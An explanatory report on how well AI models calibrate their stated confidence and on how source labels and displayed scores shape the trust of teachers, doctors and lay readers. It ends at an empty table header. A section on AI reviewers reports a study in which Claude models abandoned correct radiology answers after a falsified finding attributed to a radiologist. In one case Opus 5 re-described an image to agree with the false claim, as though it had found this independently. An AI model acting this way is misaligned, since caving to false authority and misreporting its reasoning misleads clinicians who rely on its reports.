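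Suppose the system labels 100 marks "90%" and 70 of them are right. These marks form one bin with an error of |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, so the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A teacher who approves all 100 accepts 30 wrong marks, though the label led her to expect ten. Now suppose the system also labels another 100 marks "60%", and 60 of those are right. This second bin has no error and is the same size as the first, so the expected calibration error (ECE) across all 200 marks falls from 0.20 to 0.10, even though the marks labeled "90%" are as unreliable as before.

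A perfect ECE can also be useless. If the system had put 70% on each of the first 100 marks, its ECE would be zero, but the teacher would have no idea which 30 to check. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, by asking how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The measure goes by the names AUC and AUROC.)

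The Brier score combines both concerns. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For the 100 marks at 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. By this measure, the 90% labels were no better than putting 50% on every mark, which would also score 0.25.

### How well calibrated current models are

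Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none in any of them. They add that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant tends to harm calibration even as it improves accuracy.

Results from outside tests in 2026 vary widely by model and task. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were sums, and others asked for details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better). One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence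 each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was among the newest.

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists. According to February 2026 figures in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, it answered 46% correctly with a calibration error of 50%. That is still better than in early 2025, when Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reported errors above 80% for every model tested. The leaderboard's measure penalizes large gaps between confidence and accuracy more heavily than ECE does. Some of the exam's answers may be wrong, which would make models look more overconfident than they are.

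Three studies of models from mid-2026 show how much the task matters. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had models match three short exam answers about happiness with a list of the writers' ages. Lee chose the answers because they defy stereotype, as the youngest writer wrote the most formal one. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model list open geometry problems it had at least an even chance of solving, state a probability for each, and then attempt them.

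| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Share right | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial questions | 98% | 83% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial questions | 92% | 89% | Sánchez |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Matching texts to ages | 64% | 63% | Lee |
| Claude Fable 5 | Matching texts to ages | 67% | 94% | Lee |
| DeepSeek V4 | Matching texts to ages | 88% | 23% | Lee |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Solving open problems | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |

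GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident about the financial documents, but its confidence about the ages was about right on average. Fable 5 was nearly calibrated on the documents and very underconfident about the ages. A confidence grade that a school has found reliable for spelling tests may therefore be useless for history essays.

Even when a model's average confidence matches its average accuracy, that doesn't show that its more confident answers are more likely to be right. For five of the six models Lee tested, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Lee concludes that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects which model someone asked. The study used only three texts, all chosen to mislead, so it can't show how common this is.

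In the geometry results, by contrast, the model's probabilities were far too high but still ranked the problems usefully. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Mathematicians could sensibly use such probabilities to choose which problems to try first, without treating them as the actual chances of success. The design may have widened the gap between the probabilities and the success rate, because a model that picks the problems on which it is most confident will tend to pick those on which it is most overconfident.

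Sánchez's figures overstate the models' overconfidence, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their wording. Across six models, 72% of the answers graded wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more, and a provisional rescoring lowered this to about 50%. Even at 50%, a high confidence rating is a poor reason to skip checking an answer.

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve a model's calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they worked through a problem. On logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 after reasoning. Calibration can also vary between a model's confidence levels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that when GPT-5.2 filled gaps in proofs, its highest confidence level was off by less than one percentage point,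 while another level was off by 50.

The safest course for a school is to have teachers mark a sample of its own students' essays without seeing the system's marks, and count how often the marks the system gave with "90%" confidence were right. Islam's 50 messages suggest that even a small sample can reveal a large error, though it would not measure a small error precisely.

### Rare conditions

A system's accuracy figures can be correct and still mislead when the system looks for something rare. Suppose 2% of essays contain copied passages. The marking system flags 90% of these essays (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the rest (its specificity). A teacher who sees a flag may think the essay is 90% or 95% likely to contain copying.

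Among 10,000 essays, 200 contain copied passages, and the system flags 180 of them. Of the 9,800 honest essays it flags 5%, or 490. That makes 670 flags, of which 180 are right:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 0.27$$

The flag is useful because about 27% of flagged essays contain copying, compared with 2% of all essays, and only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged essays contain any. But a teacher who punished every flagged pupil would punish 490 who hadn't copied along with the 180 who had.

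The supplier may have reported a much better figure in good faith. If half the essays in its test had contained copied passages, 95% of the flags would have been right. Only the rate of copying differs between the test and the school. For the same reason, a confidence score that is well calibrated on one group of essays can be badly calibrated on another.

### What "high certainty" means in medicine

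A person's confidence can be just as hard to interpret as a model's, but some professions have defined what their grades mean. Medical reviewers and guideline panels, for example, use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the evidence for a treatment's effect on four levels. "High" means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means that it is probably close but could be substantially different. "Low" means that it may well be substantially different, and "very low" means that it probably is.

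Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the grade for five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as patients knowing which treatment they had.
- **Inconsistency:** studies that disagree with one another without explanation.
- **Indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from the ones in question.
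- **Imprecision:** too few patients or events to pin down the effect.
- **Publication bias:** signs that studies with disappointing results never appeared.

They can also raise the grade of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

Suppose several trials suggest that a drug prevents strokes in people over 80. Reviewers might lower the grade to moderate because many patients dropped out, and then to low because most patients were under 60. A doctor who reads "low" can look up both reasons, and may disagree with the second if she thinks the drug works the same at any age.

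A GRADE level describes the evidence, while a model's 90% confidence usually describes its own answer. Reviewers can therefore be quite sure that a body of evidence deserves a "very low" rating. GRADE also doesn't specify what share of "high" estimates should hold up, so nobody can compute an expected calibration error (ECE) for it directly. GRADE is useful because reviewers share a definition of each level and record their reasons for choosing it. A model can easily output "moderate certainty", but the phrase means what it does in a medical review only if someone has examined the studies for the flaws GRADE covers.

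### Machine ratings of medical evidence

Risk of bias is convenient for testing whether models can do this, because published reviews often give human judgments for each trial. It is only one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a grade, so a good result would leave much of the grade untested. Experts also judge risk of bias inconsistently, as Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*.

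Models do best when the paper they are assessing more or less states the answer. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* summarizes earlier work in which models were more than 85% accurate with a checklist that relied on finding explicit statements. In one study, accuracy was as low as 57% on some parts of RoB 2, a newer tool from the review organization Cochrane that requires more judgment.

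*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found a similar split. On whether researchers had randomized patients properly, the model agreed with human reviewers about as often as humans agree with each other. On a trial's overall risk of bias, it agreed with them more often than some pairs of human reviewers in earlier studies agreed with each other, but clearly less often than the best pairs, which agreed about 80% of the time.

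Newer models show the same pattern on a related task. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on STROBE, a checklist of what an observational study should report. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting items. But agreement between Gemini 3 Pro and the senior reviewer was −0.25, worse than chance, on how a study had handled patients who dropped out, an item that also matters for judging bias.

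Some results are more favorable. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) added models' answers to those of three experts on papers about microbes and cancer, and checked whether this lowered the group's agreement. A model passes this test if it isn't an outlier. At least two of the three experts gave the same answer 92% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.34 on one standard measure. Matching experts who disagree this much is easier and proves less. The comparison is still fair for anyone who would otherwise rely on a single expert.

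The evidence supports using models for a first pass over what a paper reports. It gives much less support for treating a model's "low risk of bias" rating, let alone its "high certainty" rating, as equivalent to a reviewer's.

### What readers infer from confidence

A well-calibrated number is useful only if readers interpret it correctly, and often they have no number, just the tone of an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested what people infer from that tone. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers recorded the models' internal probabilities but did not show them to the participants.

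Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Among those who judged GPT-3.5, the calibration error was about 0.29, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance, they scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers did not receive it.

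The overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' internal confidence was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high even if that expectation was reasonable. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

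In a second experiment, the researchers gave people explanations in three lengths that began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People trusted the more confident wording more. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

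To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers then went back to the second experiment and kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that wording that reflects the model's confidence can help readers, though nobody in the study used a system whose wording always did so.

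Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers, because knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also answered the questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

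The teacher is better placed than they were, because if a well-calibrated "50%" appears beside the 5, she can pick up the paper copy and read the second page. The display seems most likely to help people who have the evidence, skill and time to act on a warning. It can't help with errors that come with high confidence, and a system that never received the second page may well give its 5 a confidence of 90%.

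## Whether naming the source changes how far people defer

If the school replaced the words "AI-suggested mark" beside the 5 with "Marked by a colleague" and changed nothing else, the new label would be false, but it might still affect how far the teacher moves the mark. Researchers study this effect by showing participants the same judgment and randomly assigning the source label each one sees. Real AI ratings differ from human ones in style, length and accuracy, and a reader may respond to any of these. When the rating is the same for everyone, only the label can explain a systematic difference in their responses.

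The results seem contradictory. Depending on the experiment, the word "AI" made people defer more, made them say they would defer less, or didn't change what they did.

### One wrong mark with two labels

The closest match to the teacher's situation is a survey experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (June 2026). They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI grading system had.

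The mark of 5 was always wrong by three points. It was too low in the harsh version, where the pupil had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the pupil had only one right and deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. Each teacher saw one version and entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

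The outcome was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's mark} - \text{fair mark}|$$

Suppose a teacher sees the harsh 5 and raises it to 7. Her gap is |7 − 8| = 1, whereas it would have been 3 if she had left the 5 alone. Raising the mark to 9 would also give a gap of 1, because the gap doesn't depend on whether a mark is too high or too low.

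When the 5 was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 for teachers who thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 for those who thought an AI had. The raw difference of 0.20 is about 14% of the colleague figure. Adjusting for characteristics such as age, subject, county and usual leniency raised the difference to 0.30, or 22%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.10 to 0.50, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The effect also held when Goulas and colleagues moved the "fair" mark up or down by a point.

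The label had a modest effect on marks. Assuming no teacher gave more than 8, the pupil received about 6.6 on average when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 6.4 when it was labelled as a machine's, so most of the shortfall from 8 occurred with either label.

When the 5 was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label. The adjusted difference of −0.11 was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough that an effect as large as the one for harsh marks remains possible. An analysis that combined the two versions provides better evidence that direction matters, because it found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

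Teachers also corrected less of the error when a mark was too lenient than when it was too harsh, whoever had given it. Perhaps they dislike taking marks away from a pupil. The finding that they corrected lenient marks "equally well" therefore compares the two labels, not lenient marks with harsh ones.

Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, leaves out the lenient marks, and its title is misleading about trust. Teachers rated the AI grader well below the colleague, and their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Although they trusted the AI less, they corrected its harsh mark less than they corrected the colleague's.

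Some teachers added comments to the survey, and three quarters of their reservations were about moral blind spots, such as a machine's inability to allow for a pupil's illness or home life. Those are mostly reasons to raise a harsh mark, yet teachers corrected harsh marks less when the marks were labelled as coming from an AI.

### Why the harsh mark stood

Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." She adds that people don't give lenient machines the same benefit of the doubt.

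Support for this comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. After entering a mark, each teacher rated the grader's ability, intent, fairness and sense of responsibility, as well as their own understanding of the grader's reasons. The "indirect effect" through ability is the AI label's effect on the ability rating multiplied by how strongly that rating predicts the gap.

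For harsh marks, the indirect effect through rated ability was 0.218, or 73% of the total of 0.300, and the effect through rated responsibility was 0.143, or 47%. These add up to more than 100% because teachers who rate a grader as able also tend to rate it as responsible. The other three ratings had no significant indirect effect. For lenient marks, all five indirect effects were negative, from −0.14 to −0.30. Teachers rated the AI lower on all five ratings, and those who rated a grader lower corrected its lenient mark more fully.

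This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Teachers rated the grader after they had entered a mark, so those who had just let a 5 stand had a reason to think well of whoever gave it. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. They also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that teachers let the harsh mark stand because the AI seemed more able.

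Another of their results suggests a different reading. Teachers' opinion of a colleague depended on whether the colleague had been harsh or lenient, but their opinion of the AI was much the same either way. Teachers may see a harsh 5 from a colleague as a sign of a bad mood or a grudge, which a second marker should correct, but see the same 5 from an AI as the application of a rule. This would explain how teachers could think little of the AI and still hesitate to overrule it, though the experiment didn't test the idea directly.

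The AI label had its largest effects on harsh marks among humanities teachers (0.53 points), those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). Among their counterparts, the effect was small and not significant. That doesn't show that the groups differ, and for some comparisons, including age, the confidence intervals overlap. Still, the results don't support the hope that people who are comfortable with technology will be better at catching its mistakes.

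Humanities teachers in this experiment had the same kind of list of right and wrong answers as everyone else. The quality of an essay is more open to argument than a sum, but that ambiguity could explain their deference only if they carried over a habit from their ordinary work.

The list made checking so easy that the experiment mainly measured teachers' reluctance to overrule a mark they could see was wrong. The history essay with the missing page is harder because nobody has told the teacher the fair mark, but the machine makes the same error, giving a 5 to work that deserves an 8.

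### Doctors who disliked the AI's advice and followed it

Doctors also deferred to an AI more than their stated opinion of it would suggest, though not more than they deferred to a person. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays each, with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis for each X-ray. Human experts wrote all eight suggestions, two of which were wrong. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI system, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

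The 138 radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI. The other 127 physicians, who worked in internal or emergency medicine and had less training in reading X-rays, did not rate it significantly differently. The label did not significantly change how often either group got the diagnosis right. Accuracy depended instead on whether the advice was correct. Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better.

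Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases where they received wrong advice, and 28% were right in both. For the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. Not all of these errors were due to deference. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so it is unknown how many physicians would have missed the same findings without it, and some cases depended on parts of an X-ray where readers often overlook disease.

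Gaube and colleagues suggest several reasons why the radiologists' low opinion of the AI didn't protect them. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought. They also point to anchoring. Once a physician has read "no fracture", she may look for features that fit, whoever wrote the words.

The radiologists' dislike of AI advice may not be fixed either. In a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice higher when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human radiologist. All the advice in that experiment was correct, whereas a quarter of it was wrong in the earlier one. Physicians who saw the supposed AI make a mistake in the earlier experiment may have judged the rest of its advice more harshly,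 as research on algorithm aversion would predict.

Experiments on public-sector decisions also found no special deference to machines. When a prediction of a teacher's performance conflicted with other evidence, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. However, they were inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of its source. In that setting, a match with prejudice seems to have influenced participants more than the source of the prediction did.

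### Lay people and medical advice

Lay people usually say they prefer a human source, at least for health advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with a total of 2,280 people. Everyone read the same four exchanges, each consisting of a patient's online question and the answer, on topics such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them, but each group was told that they came from a physician, an AI or both.

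People rated the answers as more reliable and more empathetic when the label named only a physician, though the differences were small, mostly between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. The label didn't affect how easy people found the answers to understand, so mentioning AI didn't simply lower their opinion of everything. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice labeled as involving AI.

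At the end of that experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the answers. About 19% did so in the physician group, 19% in the AI group and 23% in the group told that both were involved, and the differences were not significant. Saving a link shows curiosity about a service, and someone might save it without ever following the advice. But it was the only behavior the researchers observed rather than asked about, and the preference for physicians did not appear there.

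Mentioning AI can also lower people's opinion of the doctor, which gives doctors who know this a reason not to disclose that they use it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned any use of AI. Their average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.32 when the doctor used AI only for administration, and to 3.15 when the doctor used it for treatment.

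Lay people may rely on labels because they have little else to judge by. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked participants to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written the answer to a medical question. Participants were right between 50% and 53% of the time, which is about chance. Their average confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

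Shekar and colleagues had four physicians sort an AI's answers by accuracy. Lay people who didn't know the source rated even the inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. When the researchers added source labels in a further experiment, people trusted the accurate AI answers more if the label said a doctor had given them. Medical experts also rated the AI's answers higher when they didn't know the source.

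### The "AI nurse"

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested whether giving software a professional title makes people trust it more. In July 2025, 1,502 American adults read health advice from one of three sources: a licensed nurse writing through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which the survey described as a general-purpose system.

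On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI sources was not significant, so the AI nurse's title and claimed medical training did not measurably raise its average rating. Participants may have thought ChatGPT already knew enough medicine, or trusted it because they had heard of it.

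Participants' ratings depended on the content of the advice as well as its source. Some participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated whether the patient should follow the advice on a four-point scale, giving the expected advice 3.40 and the surprising advice 3.12. This difference of 0.28 was larger than the 0.16 difference between the human nurse and the AI nurse, and it was greatest when the stakes were high.

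Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more skeptical of medicine thought the AI nurse was more competent. They measured skepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". The correlation was weak (0.18) and the analysis exploratory, but they found no such link for ChatGPT or the human nurse. Earlier research found that people with these views often delay or avoid seeing a doctor. Some of them might therefore take an AI nurse's advice with no human clinician to correct it, which makes the persona riskier than its poor average rating suggests.

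### Bad arguments under a human name

The medical experiments mostly measured how much people trusted sound advice. A human label could do more harm if it made people worse at spotting errors they could otherwise catch, and one recent experiment suggests it does. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One example was the argument that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal for generations, so people should stick to the tradition. Judging such an argument takes no outside knowledge because the flaw is in the comment itself.

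Each participant saw one source label throughout, or none. In reality, humans had written all the comments with AI assistance.

| Label | Average logic rating of comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The first two labels raised the ratings of bad arguments by nearly a point, but ratings of sound comments were similar under every label. People who saw either of those two labels also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which fits the idea that they read less carefully. They were no less confident in their judgments.

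The AI label, by contrast, did not work as a warning. People rated flawed comments no lower with it than with no label.

The difference in ratings between "no label" and "human" is puzzling, because most readers would presumably assume that a person had written an unlabeled news comment. Perhaps being told that a human wrote something reassures people more than assuming it does, or perhaps participants in a 2026 study suspected AI by default. The effect is also far larger than in the medical experiments, so it would be wise to wait for a replication before relying on its size.

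The order of the words in the mixed labels also mattered. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas that a person had refined. This may explain why naming a physician alongside the AI didn't help in the experiments by Reis and colleagues. Their second experiment put the AI first, describing that source as a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised and supplemented. A school might describe the same approved 5 as "marked by the teacher with AI support" or "marked by AI and checked by the teacher", and these results suggest that parents would read the two differently.

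### AI models as reviewers

Some organizations also use AI models to check ratings, and a source label might influence those models too. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' ratings of the logic barely changed with the label, and all three rated the fallacies lower than the human participants did on average.

A small test with medical images gave a very different result. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding, either as the output of an image-analysis tool it had called or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The researchers measured commission errors as the share of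 correct first answers that the model then gave up.

Claude Opus 5 gave up one of 13 correct answers when the false finding was attributed to the tool, and ten of 13 when it was attributed to the radiologist. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 20% and 87%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up most of its correct answers in both conditions (83% and 89%).

Roy and colleagues don't credit this to the word "radiologist". The tool's finding arrived as structured data, and the radiologist's as ordinary text in the conversation. The models may have discounted anything that arrived as structured data, or treated text in the conversation as something the user wanted them to accept. Sonnet 5 also didn't call the tool in seven of the 15 cases where it had answered correctly, so it never saw the false finding, but the test still counted those cases as resistance. A fair comparison would deliver both findings in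 the same way and use many more than 20 questions.

Whatever the cause, the models' explanations hid what had happened. In one case, Opus 5 first described both domes of the diaphragm as normally shaped. After the false claim, it said the same image showed that this shape was lost, and noted that this agreed with the radiologist. Someone who read only the second answer would think two readers had independently found the same thing.

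### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing what people say with what they do. Teachers, radiologists and lay people usually rated the AI source lower when asked about it. But teachers corrected its harsh marks less, radiologists followed its advice just as often, and lay people were just as likely to save the link. A school whose staff say in a survey that they distrust the marking system has therefore learned little about whether they will correct its marks.

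This doesn't account for everything, because the human label in the fallacy experiment changed how people judged the arguments as well as how much they trusted the commenter. But rating an argument commits people to less than signing a mark or a diagnosis does, and nobody knows whether the participants would have acted on the comments they rated highly.

Participants' expertise affects how far they defer, but not in a consistent direction. The professional forecasters in the weight-on-advice research relied less on algorithms than lay people did, while among the Greek teachers the more highly educated seemed to defer more. For a patient who can't judge an answer, "a licensed doctor wrote this" is useful information, so giving it weight is not a bias. An expert looking at the X-ray has better evidence than the label, but experts with such evidence could still be biased by the label.

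The direction of the error probably explains more. People seem readier to accept a judgment that fits what they expect of the source or the case. They commonly picture machines as strict, so they would expect harsh marks from an AI rather than generous ones. People also responded better to health advice they expected than to surprising advice, whatever the source. Among teachers, an AI label led to automation bias when marks were harsh but had no significant effect when they were lenient, so an experiment that tested only one kind would have missed the difference.

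There is little evidence for the plausible idea that labels matter most when people can't check the answer. Lay people struggled to judge medical answers, yet labels had only small effects on them. Teachers with an answer key and readers with a complete argument in front of them still responded to the label. The later X-ray experiment came closest to a direct test because it varied both the label and whether marks on the image supported the advice. Physicians were most accurate when an AI label came with such marks. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the marks would have helped anyone catch an error.

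### What the labels can do

People give a rating more credit when it is labeled as coming from a human or an expert, regardless of its content. Some of that credit is deserved if an expert examined the case, but none of it is if a machine produced the rating, and the fallacy experiment suggests that flawed work gains the most from the label. A conference reviewer who signs a chatbot's weak criticism may therefore do more damage than one who signs a good criticism, both because the criticism is weak and because the signature may make the area chair read it less critically.

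An AI label removes that unearned credit and prevents misattribution as long as readers notice it, but many may not. In the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, 137 people, about 9% of those recruited, couldn't correctly name the source of the advice at the end, although they had just read four examples. Both this team and Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who failed such a check, so their results describe people who had taken in the label. Fewer people would probably notice a small gray "AI" in the corner of a marking screen.

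Even when people notice the label, there is little sign that it makes them look harder for errors. Physicians missed as much with the label as without it, and news readers were no more critical. Gallegos and others, cited by Nahar and colleagues, found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The label may even do some harm when the suggested mark is too harsh. If an essay deserves an 8 and the teacher sees a suggested 5, the pupil would be slightly better off if the teacher believed the 5 came from a colleague.

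The harm from naming the source was a fraction of a mark, which is a poor reason to lie to teachers about it. A false label would also bring back every problem of not knowing the source. But a school that adds "AI-suggested mark" to its screens should not count the label as a check on the marks. To find out whether teachers are checking, it could insert some marks it knows to be wrong, half too harsh and half too lenient, and see how many the teachers correct.

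## How a displayed score shifts a reviewer's own judgment

When a mark of 5 was too harsh, the Greek teachers left much of the error uncorrected regardless of who they were told had given it, so seeing a mark seems to have mattered more than being told its source. A displayed score can pull a reviewer's estimate toward it, narrow her search for contrary evidence, keep influencing her after she sees evidence against it, and make her less willing to say she doesn't know. Some deference is still sensible, because the score may be right more often than she is.

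### Anchoring

Suppose the teacher reads both pages of the history essay before opening the marking screen and decides on an 8. She then sees the system's 5 and enters 6.5. Weight on advice expresses how far she moved:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}} = \frac{6.5 - 8}{5 - 8} = 0.5$$

A weight of 0 would mean she kept her 8, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the 5. A negative weight would mean she moved away from the advice, for instance to a 9.

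A weight of 0.5 isn't in itself a sign of bias. If two markers are equally accurate and make independent errors, the average of their marks, which a weight of 0.5 produces, tends to be more accurate than either mark. By this standard, people often give advice too little weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward the advice they received. But the system in this example marked only half an essay, so the teacher should have given its score of 5 almost no weight, and her 1.5-point move toward it was an error.

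If a reviewer sees the AI's score before she starts reading, nobody can calculate how much weight she gave it, because she has no first estimate to compare with her final one.

Rosbach and colleagues measured this shift in the tumour-cell experiment described earlier. The 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in the same 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI model's predictions. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share needed for direct DNA sequencing. An overestimate can cause harm because a laboratory may then test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that it found nothing.

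Experts gave up a correct judgment for a wrong AI answer in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. That total includes cases in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so the rate must have been higher when the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. Experts abandoned a correct judgment equally often with and without it (19 times in 280 in each condition). The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference is tentative because each group had only 19 cases. Across all assisted estimates, the average weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

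The weights are probably too high. Rosbach and colleagues kept every value between 0 and 1 by using a version of the formula that ignores whether an expert moved toward or away from the AI's estimate. An expert who first said 40%, saw the AI's 50% and then said 30% would get a weight of 0.33, even though she moved away from the advice. People rarely repeat an estimate exactly after two weeks, and no group did the task twice without AI, so some of the apparent deference may be ordinary variation. Hurried estimates may also vary more, which could explain part of the increase under time pressure.

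Wrong advice had a much larger effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram appeared beside a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the size of each group.

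| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
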